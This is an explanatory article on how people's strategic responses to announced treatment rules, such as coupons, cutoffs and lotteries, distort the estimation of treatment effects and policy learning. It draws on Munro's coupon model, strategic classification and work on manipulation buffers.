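# Strategic responses to treatment rules and misreported beliefs: effects on estimation and policy learning

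## What changes when people know the rule

Online shops sometimes send a discount coupon to customers who put goods in a cart and leave without paying. Customers who notice the pattern have a reason to leave goods in the cart on purpose. The same problem arises whenever a decision maker uses what people report or do to decide who gets something. Economists call the thing at stake, such as a coupon, a grant or a college place, the treatment. A treatment rule is an announced policy that sets each person's probability of getting the treatment based on what the decision maker observes about them. A strategic response is any change in people's reports or behaviour caused by the rule. Once people respond, the data depend on the rule in force, so an estimate made under one rule can be wrong under another.

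Dennis Zhang, Hengchen Dai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of cart coupons on the Chinese platform Alibaba, with more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers (*The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms*). The coupons went to a random subset of eligible customers. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (Munro, 2020) reports that customers had to leave a product in the cart for 24 hours to be eligible. Sales of the promoted products doubled on the day of the promotion. Over the following month, though, customers in the coupon group put a larger share of the products they viewed into their carts and paid slightly less for what they bought.

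These later changes were tiny, at 0.41% for the carts and 0.02% for the prices, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment*, which summarises an earlier working paper on 1 million users. The researchers say only that customers were "possibly" after more coupons, whereas Munro writes that customers left in the cart things they might otherwise have bought immediately. The trial recorded carts and prices but did not measure motive directly, so the cautious wording seems right. Alibaba still took the result seriously. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the company decided against expanding the programme aggressively, and Greenbaum (2019), in *Olin study*, reports that it dropped cart promotions altogether.

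### The best rule when nobody responds

The standard analysis starts with two potential outcomes for each person, Y(1) if the person gets the treatment and Y(0) if not. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect of treatment on that person. Nobody observes this effect, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't.

Suppose a sale earns the shop $10 at full price and $5 with a coupon. Munro distinguishes always-buyers, who buy with or without the coupon, from reluctant buyers, who buy only with it. For an always-buyer, Y(0) is $10 and Y(1) is $5, so the coupon costs the shop $5. For simplicity, assume a reluctant buyer is sure to buy with the coupon. Then Y(0) is zero and Y(1) is $5, so the coupon earns the shop $5. The shop would like to send coupons only to reluctant buyers, but it cannot see who they are. It sees only covariates, which are characteristics or reports such as whether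 the goods sat in the cart overnight.

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average effect among people who share a covariate value x:

τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ]

Write π(x) for the probability of treatment that the rule attaches to x. The expected outcome over the whole population is then

Σ Pr(X = x) · { E[ Y(0) | X = x ] + π(x) · τ(x) }

with the sum running over all values of x. Each π(x) appears once, multiplied by its own τ(x), so the decision maker can settle each group separately. Where τ(x) is positive, raising π(x) always helps and the best value is 1. Where it is negative the best value is 0, and where it is exactly zero the choice makes no difference. The best rule therefore gives treatment to exactly the groups with a positive CATE.

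*Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) uses this benchmark and mainly examines how close a planner can come to it with only the sample from a randomised experiment. The natural method is to compare the average outcomes of treated and untreated people within each covariate group, and to treat the group if the treated average is higher. Policy learning is economists' term for the general task of using data to choose the treatment rule with the best expected outcome.

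The argument holds under two conditions. First, the decision maker must be free to treat as many people as they like, because when places are limited, one applicant's chance of treatment depends on what the others do. Second, the covariates must not depend on the rule, so Pr(X = x) and τ(x) in the sum above must stay the same whatever π the decision maker picks. If an experiment assigns coupons at random, without regard to carts, shoppers have no reason to fill a cart to get a coupon, so the experiment's estimates describe shoppers without that incentive.

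### The order of play

Munro drops the condition on covariates and sets the problem out as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other side responds to it:

1. The decision maker announces the rule π.
2. Each person chooses which covariate value to show, given the rule, the value they put on treatment and the cost of showing something other than their default.
3. The decision maker assigns treatment at random, with probability π(x) for a person who shows x.
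4. Outcomes appear.

Only step 2 is new. In that step, each person chooses a best response, meaning the report or action with the highest utility given the rule and what others do. Because these choices depend on the rule, the rule affects who ends up showing x, so the CATE now has two arguments, τ(π, x).

A shop might have 100 reluctant buyers, who always dawdle over the cart, and 120 always-buyers, who normally pay at once. Before the shop announces a coupon for dawdling, all the dawdlers are reluctant buyers and the CATE among them is $5. If 60 always-buyers start to dawdle to get the coupon, and its effect on each of them is −$5, the CATE among dawdlers falls to (100 × 5 − 60 × 5) / 160, or $1.25. If all 120 join in, it falls to about minus 45 cents. A shop that applied Manski's rule to these new data would withdraw the coupon. The 120 would then go back to paying at once, and applying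 the rule to the next batch of data would lead the shop to offer the coupon again.

Munro notes that there may be no rule that treats exactly the groups with a positive CATE under that same rule. Even if one exists, it may not be the best rule, because fewer people imitate the targeted group when its members receive a coupon with a probability below one.

The game assumes that people know the current rule and look no further ahead than the current round. In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, where places are limited, people instead respond to the rule from the previous round.

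### False reports, changed behaviour and misstated beliefs

Step 2 covers several different kinds of behavior. The simplest is false reporting, as when an applicant understates household income on a form but the income itself doesn't change. The applicant may risk detection, feel guilty, or face no downside.

Changing behaviour in response to a rule alters a real fact and can burden the person who does it. The dawdling shopper really does leave the goods in the cart and has to wait for them. Such a change is gaming if it leaves the person's outcome and benefit from treatment unchanged, and improvement if it raises the underlying quality that the covariate is meant to measure. Dawdling is gaming, because an always-buyer who waits a day is still an always-buyer. An applicant who studies for an entrance test may be improving, gaming or both. It is not obvious that a decision maker should try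 to prevent such behaviour by ignoring what people do. *Rationing through Classification* (Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer, 2025) describes how basing allocation on people's actions can improve the allocation but distort the actions, so the designer has to choose how much weight to give them.

People can also misstate their beliefs about the world. A company negotiating a contract may claim to have more doubt about the project than it does. *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents* (Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in which two departments compete for a fixed budget. Each has private information relevant to the returns, and each wants the money whatever that information is. A misstated belief is harder to catch than a false income figure because there is no document to check it against, and a forecast that turns out wrong may have been honest.

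### Earlier versions of the idea

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry that people react to predictions and policies back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it was meant to forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly addressed this worry by showing that if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication.

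The best-known version in economics is Robert Lucas's critique, published in 1976 as *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Macroeconomists estimated equations for consumption, investment and wages from past data and used them to simulate alternative policies. Lucas objected that these equations summarise decisions people make in light of the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the decisions and therefore the equations. He granted that the models forecast well in the short run, but argued that this was no evidence about what a different policy would do.

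In computer science, *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies the problem for machine classification. It begins with the finding that the number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school. An admissions office could use that number, but parents who knew this would buy books and leave them unread. The paper models the problem as a game in which Jury publishes a classifier and Contestant may then alter the input at a known cost. Contestant scores +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it alters a rejected input whenever reaching an accepted one costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is accuracy with respect to the original input, so the model treats every alteration as gaming and assumes that buying books never makes the child a better student. Jury can efficiently compute a nearly optimal classifier for some kinds of cost, but for costs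 in general even a good approximation is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops the explicit cost function and assumes only that each model θ, once in use, produces its own data distribution, D(θ), which makes strategic classification a special case. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the data can shift even when nobody is manipulating anything, as when drivers all follow a navigation system to the fastest road and clog it.

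Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals that coincide when the data are fixed. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use generates. It is performatively optimal if its error on those data is no higher than any other model's error on the data that the other model would generate. Their coin-flip example, adapted here with round numbers, shows the difference. Suppose the probability of an event is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of about 72.2% is stable because it matches the resulting probability, but a forecast of 75% has the smallest expected squared error. The event then happens 72.5% of the time, so the forecast is slightly too high, but it has made the outcome easier to predict by pushing its probability further from 50%. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Computational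 Complexity of Performative Prediction* that an optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the decision maker commits first and anticipates the response, while a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does its best against what the other is already doing.

Choosing treatments is a different problem from predicting labels, even when people respond strategically in the same way. A shop that perfectly predicts who will buy after receiving a coupon will send many coupons to customers who would have bought anyway. It needs to know how much the coupon changes each customer's behaviour, but data on past customers don't record this. In strategic classification, by contrast, the training data contain the right answer for each person, who tries to obscure it. Munro therefore argues that results about strategic classifiers do not carry over directly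 to treatment choice.

### When lying is free

A design is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is a best response for everyone. In one hard case, this requirement rules out targeting altogether.

Suppose that everyone wants the treatment, that anyone can make any report without effort or penalty, and that the decision maker can neither charge people nor pay them. Suppose also that report a gives a lower probability of treatment than report b, so π(a) < π(b). A person whose true covariate is a, and who values treatment at V > 0, expects V · π(a) from telling the truth and the larger amount V · π(b) from reporting b, so the rule is not incentive-compatible. Hence an incentive-compatible rule must have π(a) = π(b) for every pair of reports. Conversely, if all the probabilities are equal, nobody gains by lying, so the incentive-compatible rules are exactly those that give everyone the same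 chance of treatment.

This holds whatever the size of V, because people who badly need the treatment and people who would merely like it have the same reason to lie. Allowing dishonest reports doesn't help either. If the probability of treatment depends on the report, everyone sends the report with the highest probability, so everyone has the same chance of treatment. The decision maker can therefore use only the average effect over the whole population, and should treat everyone if it is positive and no one if it is negative. In the shop example above, the average is minus 45 cents, so the shop sends no coupons and forgoes the $500 it could have made from the reluctant buyers.

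Kattwinkel and colleagues find a similar result in the budget case. Head office can do better by consulting the two departments than by deciding alone if and only if what one department knows is also informative about the other's returns.

Each way to avoid this conclusion drops one of its premises. The most common is to assume that lying has a cost. If reporting b instead of a costs a person c, they gain from the lie only when V · (π(b) − π(a)) exceeds c. A shopper who values the coupon at $5 and would pay $2 to avoid the wait will dawdle only if doing so raises the probability of getting a coupon by more than 40 percentage points. The shop can therefore favour dawdlers by up to that much without giving this shopper a reason to dawdle. Another way is to assume that people can lie in only one direction. In *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021), patients can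 hide that they belong to a priority category but cannot pretend to belong to one. A rule can then favour priority patients and still be safe from manipulation, provided that nobody gains by hiding.

Payments are the economist's usual remedy, but they sort people by willingness to pay, which may have little to do with the effect of treatment. For example, the $5 coupon saves an always-buyer the full $5, but a reluctant buyer, who by definition would not pay the full price, gains less than $5 from it. An always-buyer would therefore accept any price for the coupon that a reluctant buyer would. Payments work better when the people who gain most from treatment are also willing to pay most for it, or when the payment can depend on something learned later, as with a scoring rule that pays for a forecast according to what then happened.

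The remaining premise is that everyone wants the same thing. With a single good, *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) has the same constraint as above, that v · y(v) must be at least v · y(v′), where v is a person's true value, v′ is any other value they might report and y is the amount they receive. Everyone with a positive value must therefore receive the same amount. With two or more goods, v and y become lists, and a person can give up some chance of one good for a better chance of another. Suppose two applicants both prefer North College to South College. One values them at 3 and 1, the other at 2 and 1.9. Offered either a 50% chance of North or a 60% chance of South, the first applicant takes North (1.5 against 0.6) and the second takes South (1.14 against 1.0). Their choices reveal how strongly each prefers North, without any payment. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete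 Information* (2025) describes such probabilities as an imperfect substitute for payments. When valuations are spread out so that no single profile has positive probability, rules that rely on lotteries are generically not Pareto efficient, meaning that another allocation could make someone better off and nobody worse off.

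## Eligibility cutoffs when applicants can alter what is measured

Many programmes combine covariates into a score and treat everyone whose score reaches a published cutoff. If raising the score takes money or effort, applicants just below the cutoff will find it worthwhile, but those far below it will not. Whether this should concern the decision maker depends on what else changes when applicants raise their scores.

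### Gaming and improvement

A student can raise a test score by learning the material, by drilling tricks that work only on that test, or by cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, cite the educational testing researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want three of them: working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating.

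The evaluator sees only the scores, but can choose how much each one counts. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Assume that marks rise in proportion to effort. An hour of study adds 2 marks to each piece of work, an hour spent on cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour spent looking up answers adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most, so the student cheats. If the two count equally, an hour of study adds 2 marks to the final grade and an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 1.5, so the student studies. Studying remains the best choice for any weight on the test between a third and two thirds.

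If each trick had added 5 marks an hour, no weights would have worked, because the student could match an hour of study with 24 minutes of each trick and have 12 minutes to spare. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule can get people to put all their effort into an activity if and only if no mix of other activities achieves at least as much on every score with less effort. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can do this, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

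Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement in terms of cause and effect. Let Y be the quality the decision maker cares about. The improvement that a rule f brings about is

I(f) = E[ Y after people respond to f ] − E[ Y ]

A rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even though some people game it.

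Ordinary data may not reveal whether a rule improves applicants or only changes what is measured. Suppose an employer notices that good programmers contribute more to open-source projects and starts to reward contributions. If contributing makes people better programmers, the reward improves applicants. If being a good programmer merely leads people to contribute, the reward produces more contributions but no more skill. Both accounts fit the same correlation. Miller and colleagues prove that a method that could find an improvement-inducing rule whenever one exists could also settle such questions of causal direction. The proof considers a case where applicants can alter only their contributions. A rule that raises skill then exists only if contributions cause skill, so whether the method finds one reveals the causal direction. Observational data alone generally cannot reveal this, so the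 designer needs causal knowledge from another source.

A rule can improve the desired quality even if it rewards only a consequence of that quality. For example, rewarding test scores, which are a consequence of learning, can make students learn because studying is one way to raise their scores. Miller and colleagues give a numerical example in which such a rule produces improvement because raising the cause and the consequence together is easier than faking the consequence alone.

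Credit scores provide a clearer case of gaming. Bong's *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) gives the example of joining someone else's credit-card account as an authorised user. The account's good history can raise the newcomer's credit score without changing that person's income or habits. According to *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023), a model of pure gaming must assume that no covariate in the rule causes the outcome and that people cannot change anything that causes both a covariate and the outcome. Joining an account fits these assumptions, at least if the newcomer learns nothing from using the card, but learning to budget violates them because it can raise the credit score and also make repayment more likely. Applicants can therefore raise the same score through either gaming or improvement.

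Treatment choice also requires distinguishing a better outcome from a larger benefit from treatment. A student who studies for an entrance test may then do better at any college, so that Y(1) and Y(0) rise by the same amount. The student really does improve, but the effect of a college place, Y(1) − Y(0), does not change.

### How a cutoff lets in people below it

Bong studies pure gaming with unlimited places, so one applicant's gaming does not affect another's chances of treatment. Unlike Munro, Bong defines the CATE, τ(x), on the covariates a person had before the announcement, so gaming changes that person's access to treatment but not its effect.

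The access burden is the least it would cost a person to reach covariates that the rule treats. It is zero for someone who already qualifies. If everyone values treatment at 1, a person ends up with it when the burden is at most 1. Write m(x) = 1 for people who end up treated and 0 for the rest, and π(x) = 1 for those who would qualify without changing anything. The manipulation-gap identity gives the effect of gaming on welfare, measured as the average gain from treatment:

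welfare with gaming − welfare without gaming = E[ τ(X) · (m(X) − π(X)) ]

The term in brackets is 1 for people who become eligible by gaming and 0 for everyone else, so gaming changes welfare by exactly the treatment effects of those people. Manski's rule treats everyone with a positive CATE, so the people who become eligible by gaming all have negative effects, and gaming can only lower welfare. Under a stricter rule, some of them would benefit from treatment, so gaming can raise welfare.

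Compared with an ideal allocation, which treats exactly the people who benefit, the total loss has two parts:

loss = E[ max(τ(X), 0) · (1 − m(X)) ] + E[ max(−τ(X), 0) · m(X) ]

The first part is missed beneficial treatment, the gains lost by people who would benefit from treatment but do not receive it. The second is harmful treatment, the losses of people who receive treatment but would have been better off without it.

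To find out who gets in, Bong assumes that the CATE is linear, τ(x) = β·x + δ, and that moving from x to x′ costs (λ/2)·‖x′ − x‖², where λ measures how costly changes are. The decision maker announces that everyone with a score β·x + δ of at least k will be treated. The cheapest way to raise the score by d is to change the covariates in proportion to their weights in β, which requires a move of length d/‖β‖ and costs λd²/(2‖β‖²). That is worth paying if it is at most 1, which means that d can be at most

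ρ = √(2/λ) · ‖β‖

The manipulation buffer ρ is the largest distance below the cutoff that a person would find worth closing. Everyone with τ(x) ≥ k − ρ is treated, so an announced cutoff of k works like a cutoff of k − ρ on the original scores. A cutoff of zero therefore lets in people with effects as low as −ρ. If everyone faces the same costs, announcing a cutoff of ρ brings the effective cutoff back to zero, and exactly the people who benefit are treated.

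That allocation is ideal, but some of the people it is meant to serve incur large costs to qualify. Anyone with an effect between zero and ρ would have qualified under a cutoff of zero without altering anything, but now has to raise their measured value. With quadratic costs, a person with effect s incurs a cost of (1 − s/ρ)², which is a quarter of the value of treatment if s is half of ρ and almost all of it if s is close to zero. If effects are spread evenly between zero and ρ, the average cost for this group is a third of the value of treatment. Bong's welfare measure leaves these costs out. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term social burden for the expected cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted, and finds a trade-off between keeping that burden low and making accurate decisions.

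### One cutoff for people with different costs

No single correction works if some people can change their covariates more easily than others. In Bong's example, the group that can change them more easily has a buffer of 0.90, and a second group has a buffer of 0.35. The decision maker must set the cutoff at 0.90 or above to be sure of treating nobody who would be harmed. At 0.90, the effective cutoff is zero for the first group but 0.55 for the second, so people in the second group who would gain less than 0.55 miss out. A cutoff of 0.35 gives the second group the ideal allocation, but the first group then has an effective cutoff of −0.55.

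A cutoff of 0.625, halfway between the two buffers, gives the groups effective cutoffs of −0.275 and 0.275. If effects have the same distribution in both groups and are symmetric around zero, the groups lose equally, one through harmful treatment and the other through missed benefits. Moving the cutoff either way would increase one group's loss, so 0.625 is the fairest cutoff if fairness means minimizing the larger of the two losses.

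Maximising total welfare is different again because it depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose effects are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both groups. Each group's average loss is then a quarter of the square of its effective cutoff, and the welfare-maximising cutoff is the average of the buffers weighted by group size. This cutoff is 0.79 if 80% of people are in the low-cost group. If the groups are equal in size, it is 0.625, the same as the fair cutoff.

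Setting each group's cutoff equal to its own buffer would give both groups the ideal allocation, but laws or institutional rules may forbid separate cutoffs. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) notes that, besides the financial cost of a change, groups can differ in the effort it takes, how much they value the decision, and how heavily the same expense weighs on them. When places are limited, these differences also affect which applicants displace others.

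Bong's simulations show how much the choice of cutoff matters. The simulated population has three groups, which make up 60%, 25% and 15% of it and have buffers of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35, respectively. In each of 200 runs, Bong estimated the treatment effects from 6,000 observations, treated the costs of manipulation as known, and evaluated the resulting rules on 50,000 new people. The table gives averages over the runs.

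| Rule | Cutoff | Welfare | Harmful treatment | Missed benefit | Largest group loss | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 | 87% |
| Highest welfare | 0.773 | 0.285 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 52% |
| Safe | 0.901 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 | 45% |
| Fair | 0.625 | 0.277 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 60% |
| Separate cutoffs | varies | 0.297 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 53% |

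In this simulation, ignoring gaming loses about 45% of the attainable welfare. Any of the three corrected common cutoffs recovers most of that loss, and total welfare differs by at most 0.008 among them. The choice among them mainly affects who bears the remaining loss. The worst-affected group loses 0.027 under the fair cutoff and 0.073 under the safe one.

### Learning the buffer from behaviour

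In practice the decision maker has to estimate both the treatment effects and the buffers. Records of how people responded to an earlier cutoff can help if they include original scores. If one applicant started 0.30 below the cutoff and reached it, the buffer is at least 0.30. If another member of the same group started 0.40 below and did not reach it, the buffer is less than 0.40. With enough applicants, the two bounds converge on the true value. In Bong's simulations of this method, the midpoint between the bounds had a typical error of 0.0033.

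That precision depends on everyone in a group behaving alike. When Bong added random variation to people's responses, or let them value treatment differently, some applicants who started far below the cutoff reached it while others who started nearer did not. There may be no single buffer that fits such data, and real applicants are likely to produce them.

The buffer also depends on the weights in the score. If a new estimate doubles every weight in β, the same change in covariates moves the score twice as far, so the buffer doubles. A buffer measured under last year's score may be wrong for this year's. For the same reason, when the costs are known, Bong calculates the buffer from the estimated weights, since people respond to those.

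A correct buffer does not make a cutoff safe if the estimated effects are wrong, so Bong's safety guarantee requires bounds on both kinds of error. If no estimated effect is off by more than ε and no group's buffer exceeds ρ̄, a cutoff of ρ̄ + ε is safe. Anyone who gets in must have started with an estimated effect of at least ε, and so has a true effect of at least zero. But ε has to cover the worst error for any type of person, and Bong acknowledges that valid bounds of this kind are hard to obtain. A large ε also excludes more people who would benefit.

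Bong ran a further simulation in which the decision maker estimated the effects from 6,000 people and the buffers from another 1,200. The uncorrected rule lost 0.128 relative to the ideal allocation. Setting each buffer to the midpoint of its bounds cut this loss to 0.012. Using the upper bound instead reduced the loss from harmful treatment tenfold, from 0.0036 to 0.00036, but nearly doubled the loss from missed benefits, from 0.0082 to 0.0155, so the total loss rose to 0.016. Some harm remained because some people whose true effect was negative had a positive estimated effect.

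### If people want different things or do not know the rule

The formula for ρ assumes that everyone values treatment equally. If a person values it at V instead of 1, the buffer becomes √(2V/λ) · ‖β‖, so someone who values a loan four times as much is willing to raise their score twice as far to get it. The applicants who value treatment most may not be the ones who benefit most, so a cutoff set for the average applicant will admit some eager people whom the treatment harms and exclude some less eager people whom it would help. Unequal costs cause a similar problem, but here the decision maker usually cannot see how much each applicant values treatment and so cannot set separate cutoffs.

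People must also know the rule to respond to it. Someone who doesn't know which covariates count effectively has a buffer of zero, so a cutoff raised to 0.90 to offset gaming by the well informed would exclude every uninformed person with an effect below 0.90. Keeping the rule secret from everyone may not solve this. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that the decisions themselves reveal information about the rule, and that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

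### When climbing changes the person

The most important assumption is that raising one's score never changes the benefit from treatment. At the opposite extreme, anyone who raised their score to k would also have a treatment effect of k, and a cutoff of zero would harm nobody. The reason to set a higher cutoff would then be that people within reach of it would improve themselves more to meet it.

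*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) let outcomes depend on the attributes people change. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to cutoffs for accepting qualified people. It assumes that the relation between covariates and the chance of being qualified stays the same after people change their covariates. If no one responds to the rule, the most accurate cutoff is the score at which that chance is one half. If all responses are gaming, the decision maker should add the full buffer to that score. The paper states that, with one covariate, the best cutoff under real improvement lies between the no-response and gaming cutoffs.

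The lower limit on the best cutoff holds generally, but the upper limit needs some condition on where people start. Suppose the buffer is 1 and the naive cutoff is 0, so the gaming-corrected cutoff is 1, and nearly everyone starts at 0.5. They can just reach a cutoff of 1.5, and they are more likely to be qualified after climbing to 1.5 than after climbing to 1. The best cutoff is therefore above the gaming-corrected one.

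Shrivastava and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, the gaming-corrected cutoff is never less accurate than the naive one. This result is more useful to a decision maker who does not know how much people improve. With the naive cutoff, people who start just below it improve until they have an even chance of being qualified, so accepting them is wrong half the time. With the corrected cutoff, these people do not change, and rejecting them is wrong less than half the time. People who start between the two cutoffs are accepted either way, but the corrected cutoff is higher, so they have to improve first. Decisions about everyone else are the same under both cutoffs.

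The guarantee applies to the best possible classifiers, and trained ones can fall short of it. On census income data, a classifier trained to allow for gaming had an error rate of 19.5%, compared with 40.6% for one that ignored people's responses and 6.4% for one that also allowed for improvement. On law school data, however, allowing for gaming alone raised the error from 5.3% to 30.1%. These experiments simulated the improvements, so they do not test whether people who raise their scores become better qualified, which is the causal question Miller and colleagues raised. A covariate can predict an outcome without affecting it. For example, the number of books at home can predict how well a child does at school, but buying books and leaving them unread would not help the child.

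Repeated decisions give people another reason to improve. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model a series of levels with increasing rewards, in which people who miss a cutoff are moved down. Gaming costs less than improvement but has to be repeated every round, while part of any improvement lasts. If 80% of a skill survives to the next round, and people give that round 80% as much weight as the present one, a unit of improvement now saves 64% of the cost of a unit in the next round, so its effective cost is 36% of its original cost. If that is still more than the cost of gaming, nobody improves, whatever the cutoffs.

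If it is less, the cutoffs matter. Huang and colleagues assume that reaching a higher level itself builds skill, as when a student who does well gets more attention from the teacher. If a cutoff is too low, people can game their way over it and rely on this boost for the rest of the skill they need. If it is too high, keeping up the necessary skill takes more effort than the reward is worth, and people either game or give up. In a simulation with starting points drawn from real credit scores, the best design had six levels, and nobody gamed once people's behavior had settled.

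That result was fragile. When the designer overestimated by 10% how much skill people retain, everyone ended up gaming and the design lost 82% of its value to the designer. Underestimating retention by 30% reduced that value by only 0.2%. Overestimating people's patience or underestimating how hard it is to improve also led to gaming, while errors in the opposite direction did almost no damage. A designer who is unsure should therefore assume that people forget quickly, are impatient and find it hard to improve.

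## Why the best rule may assign treatment by lottery

A lender who expects applicants to inflate their credit scores can raise the cutoff. A shop that sees only whether a customer left goods in the cart overnight has no cutoff to raise, but it can send the coupon to a random subset of the customers who qualify. Customers then have less reason to leave goods in the cart just to get the coupon. Munro shows that such a lottery can be more profitable than any rule that treats either everyone or no one in each group.

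### Two effects of raising a group's chance of treatment

If nobody responds to the rule, raising π(x) helps whenever the CATE at x is positive. If people do respond, raising π(x) also changes who shows x. Munro's theorem adds the two effects together. Write f(π, x) for the share of people who show x under the rule π. A small increase in π(x) then changes the expected outcome at the rate

f(π, x) · τ(π, x) + s(π, x)

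The first term is the direct effect, which is the size of the group times the average effect of treatment on its members, with everyone's behaviour held fixed. The second term is the strategic effect, which comes from people who change what they show because π(x) has risen. When x takes a limited number of values,

s(π, x) = Σ [ π(x′) − π(x) ] · E[ τᵢ · ∂Pr(X = x′ | τᵢ) / ∂π(x) ]

where the sum runs over every other value x′, and τᵢ is the effect of treatment on person i. Someone who switches from x′ to x changes their own chance of treatment by π(x) − π(x′), and their expected outcome changes by that amount times τᵢ. The strategic term adds this up over everyone who switches. It is negative if the switchers get a better chance of a treatment that harms them or costs the planner money, and positive if they get a better chance of one that helps.

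At the best rule, no small change in any probability can improve the outcome. For every x, one of these must therefore hold:

- π(x) is 0, and the two terms add up to zero or less.
- π(x) is 1, and they add up to zero or more.
- π(x) lies in between, and they cancel exactly.

A lottery can be the best rule even for a group that benefits from treatment on average, because the loss from strategic responses can cancel the direct gain.

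Munro calls a rule a "cutoff rule" if it treats exactly the groups whose CATE is positive under that rule. A cutoff rule cannot be the best rule if, for some group, the strategic term has the opposite sign to the direct term and is larger in magnitude. Even if this is not true of any group, a cutoff rule can still do worse than a very different rule, unless the expected outcome is concave in the treatment probabilities.

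### The coupon example step by step

In Munro's main example, a sale earns $10 at full price and $5 with a coupon, as in the shop described earlier. Half the customers are always-buyers and half are reluctant buyers, but a reluctant buyer with a coupon now buys with only 75% probability. Giving a coupon to a reluctant buyer therefore earns the shop $3.75 on average, while giving one to an always-buyer still loses the shop $5. Reluctant buyers always leave goods in the cart. Always-buyers prefer to pay at once, and their costs of waiting are spread evenly between $0 and $10.

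Suppose a full cart earns a coupon with probability p, and customers who pay at once get none.

1. An always-buyer values the coupon at $5, so a chance p of getting it is worth 5p. Those whose waiting cost is below 5p leave goods in the cart, and they make up a share p/2 of always-buyers.
2. Reluctant buyers are half of all customers and bring in 3.75p each, which adds 1.875p to average profit.
3. Always-buyers would bring in $10 each without coupons, or $5 averaged over all customers. A share p/2 of them wait, a fraction p of those get a coupon, and each coupon costs $5. The average loss is ½ · p/2 · p · 5, or 1.25p².

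Expected profit per customer is therefore

5 + 1.875p − 1.25p²

The loss grows with the square of p because a higher p attracts more imitators and gives each a better chance of a coupon. The slope, 1.875 − 2.5p, reaches zero at p = 0.75. The table splits the slope into direct and strategic parts.

| p | Always-buyers who wait | Direct term | Strategic term | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.875 | 0 | $5.000 |
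| 0.5 | 25% | 1.250 | −0.625 | $5.625 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.938 | −0.938 | $5.703 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.625 | −1.250 | $5.625 |

At p = 1 the direct term is still positive, because the coupon earns an average of 83 cents per customer with a full cart. But the strategic term is negative and twice as large, so the shop gains by lowering p.

The shop could also discourage waiting by giving some coupons to customers who pay at once, but here that would lose money. When p is 0.75, raising their chance of a coupon from zero would lose money on coupons at a rate of $1.56 and save money at a rate of only 94 cents by reducing imitation.

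### When the people drawn in benefit

In Munro's second example, the strategic term has the opposite sign. A firm earns $5 from each customer who is not offered a product upgrade. The offer annoys basic customers, who then bring in only $1, but advanced customers buy the upgrade and bring in $10. The two types are equally common. The firm cannot see a customer's type, only whether the customer has completed a certification course.

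Basic customers never take the course. Some advanced customers enjoy it and would take it anyway, while others find it a burden, and their net costs range evenly from −$10 to $10. They value the upgrade at $5. If certified customers get the offer with probability p, a share ½ + p/4 of advanced customers take the course, and expected profit is

5 + 1.25p + 0.625p²

Profit rises to $6.875 at p = 1. Munro's appendix calls the profit function concave, but it is convex, though the best rule is the same either way. Here a stronger incentive attracts more of the customers the firm wants to reach, so randomising would only waste offers.

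Munro concludes that a planner should ask who would change their behaviour to get the treatment. If treating those people is worthwhile, the planner need only consider cutoff rules. Otherwise, lotteries are also worth considering, though a cutoff rule can still be best when few people would change their behaviour.

### A stable rule that is not the best one

In the coupon example, p = 1 is stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense. A shop that sends a coupon to every full cart and then re-estimates the effects from the resulting data finds +$0.83 for full carts and −$5 for customers who pay at once, so it keeps the same rule. But p = 1 is not optimal, because p = 0.75 earns more.

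The shop cannot discover this from data collected at p = 1, because those data do not show how many always-buyers would have paid at once if the odds had been worse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. To find the optimum, the shop has to see how profit changes with p, and Munro proposes a sequential experiment that varies the rule over time.

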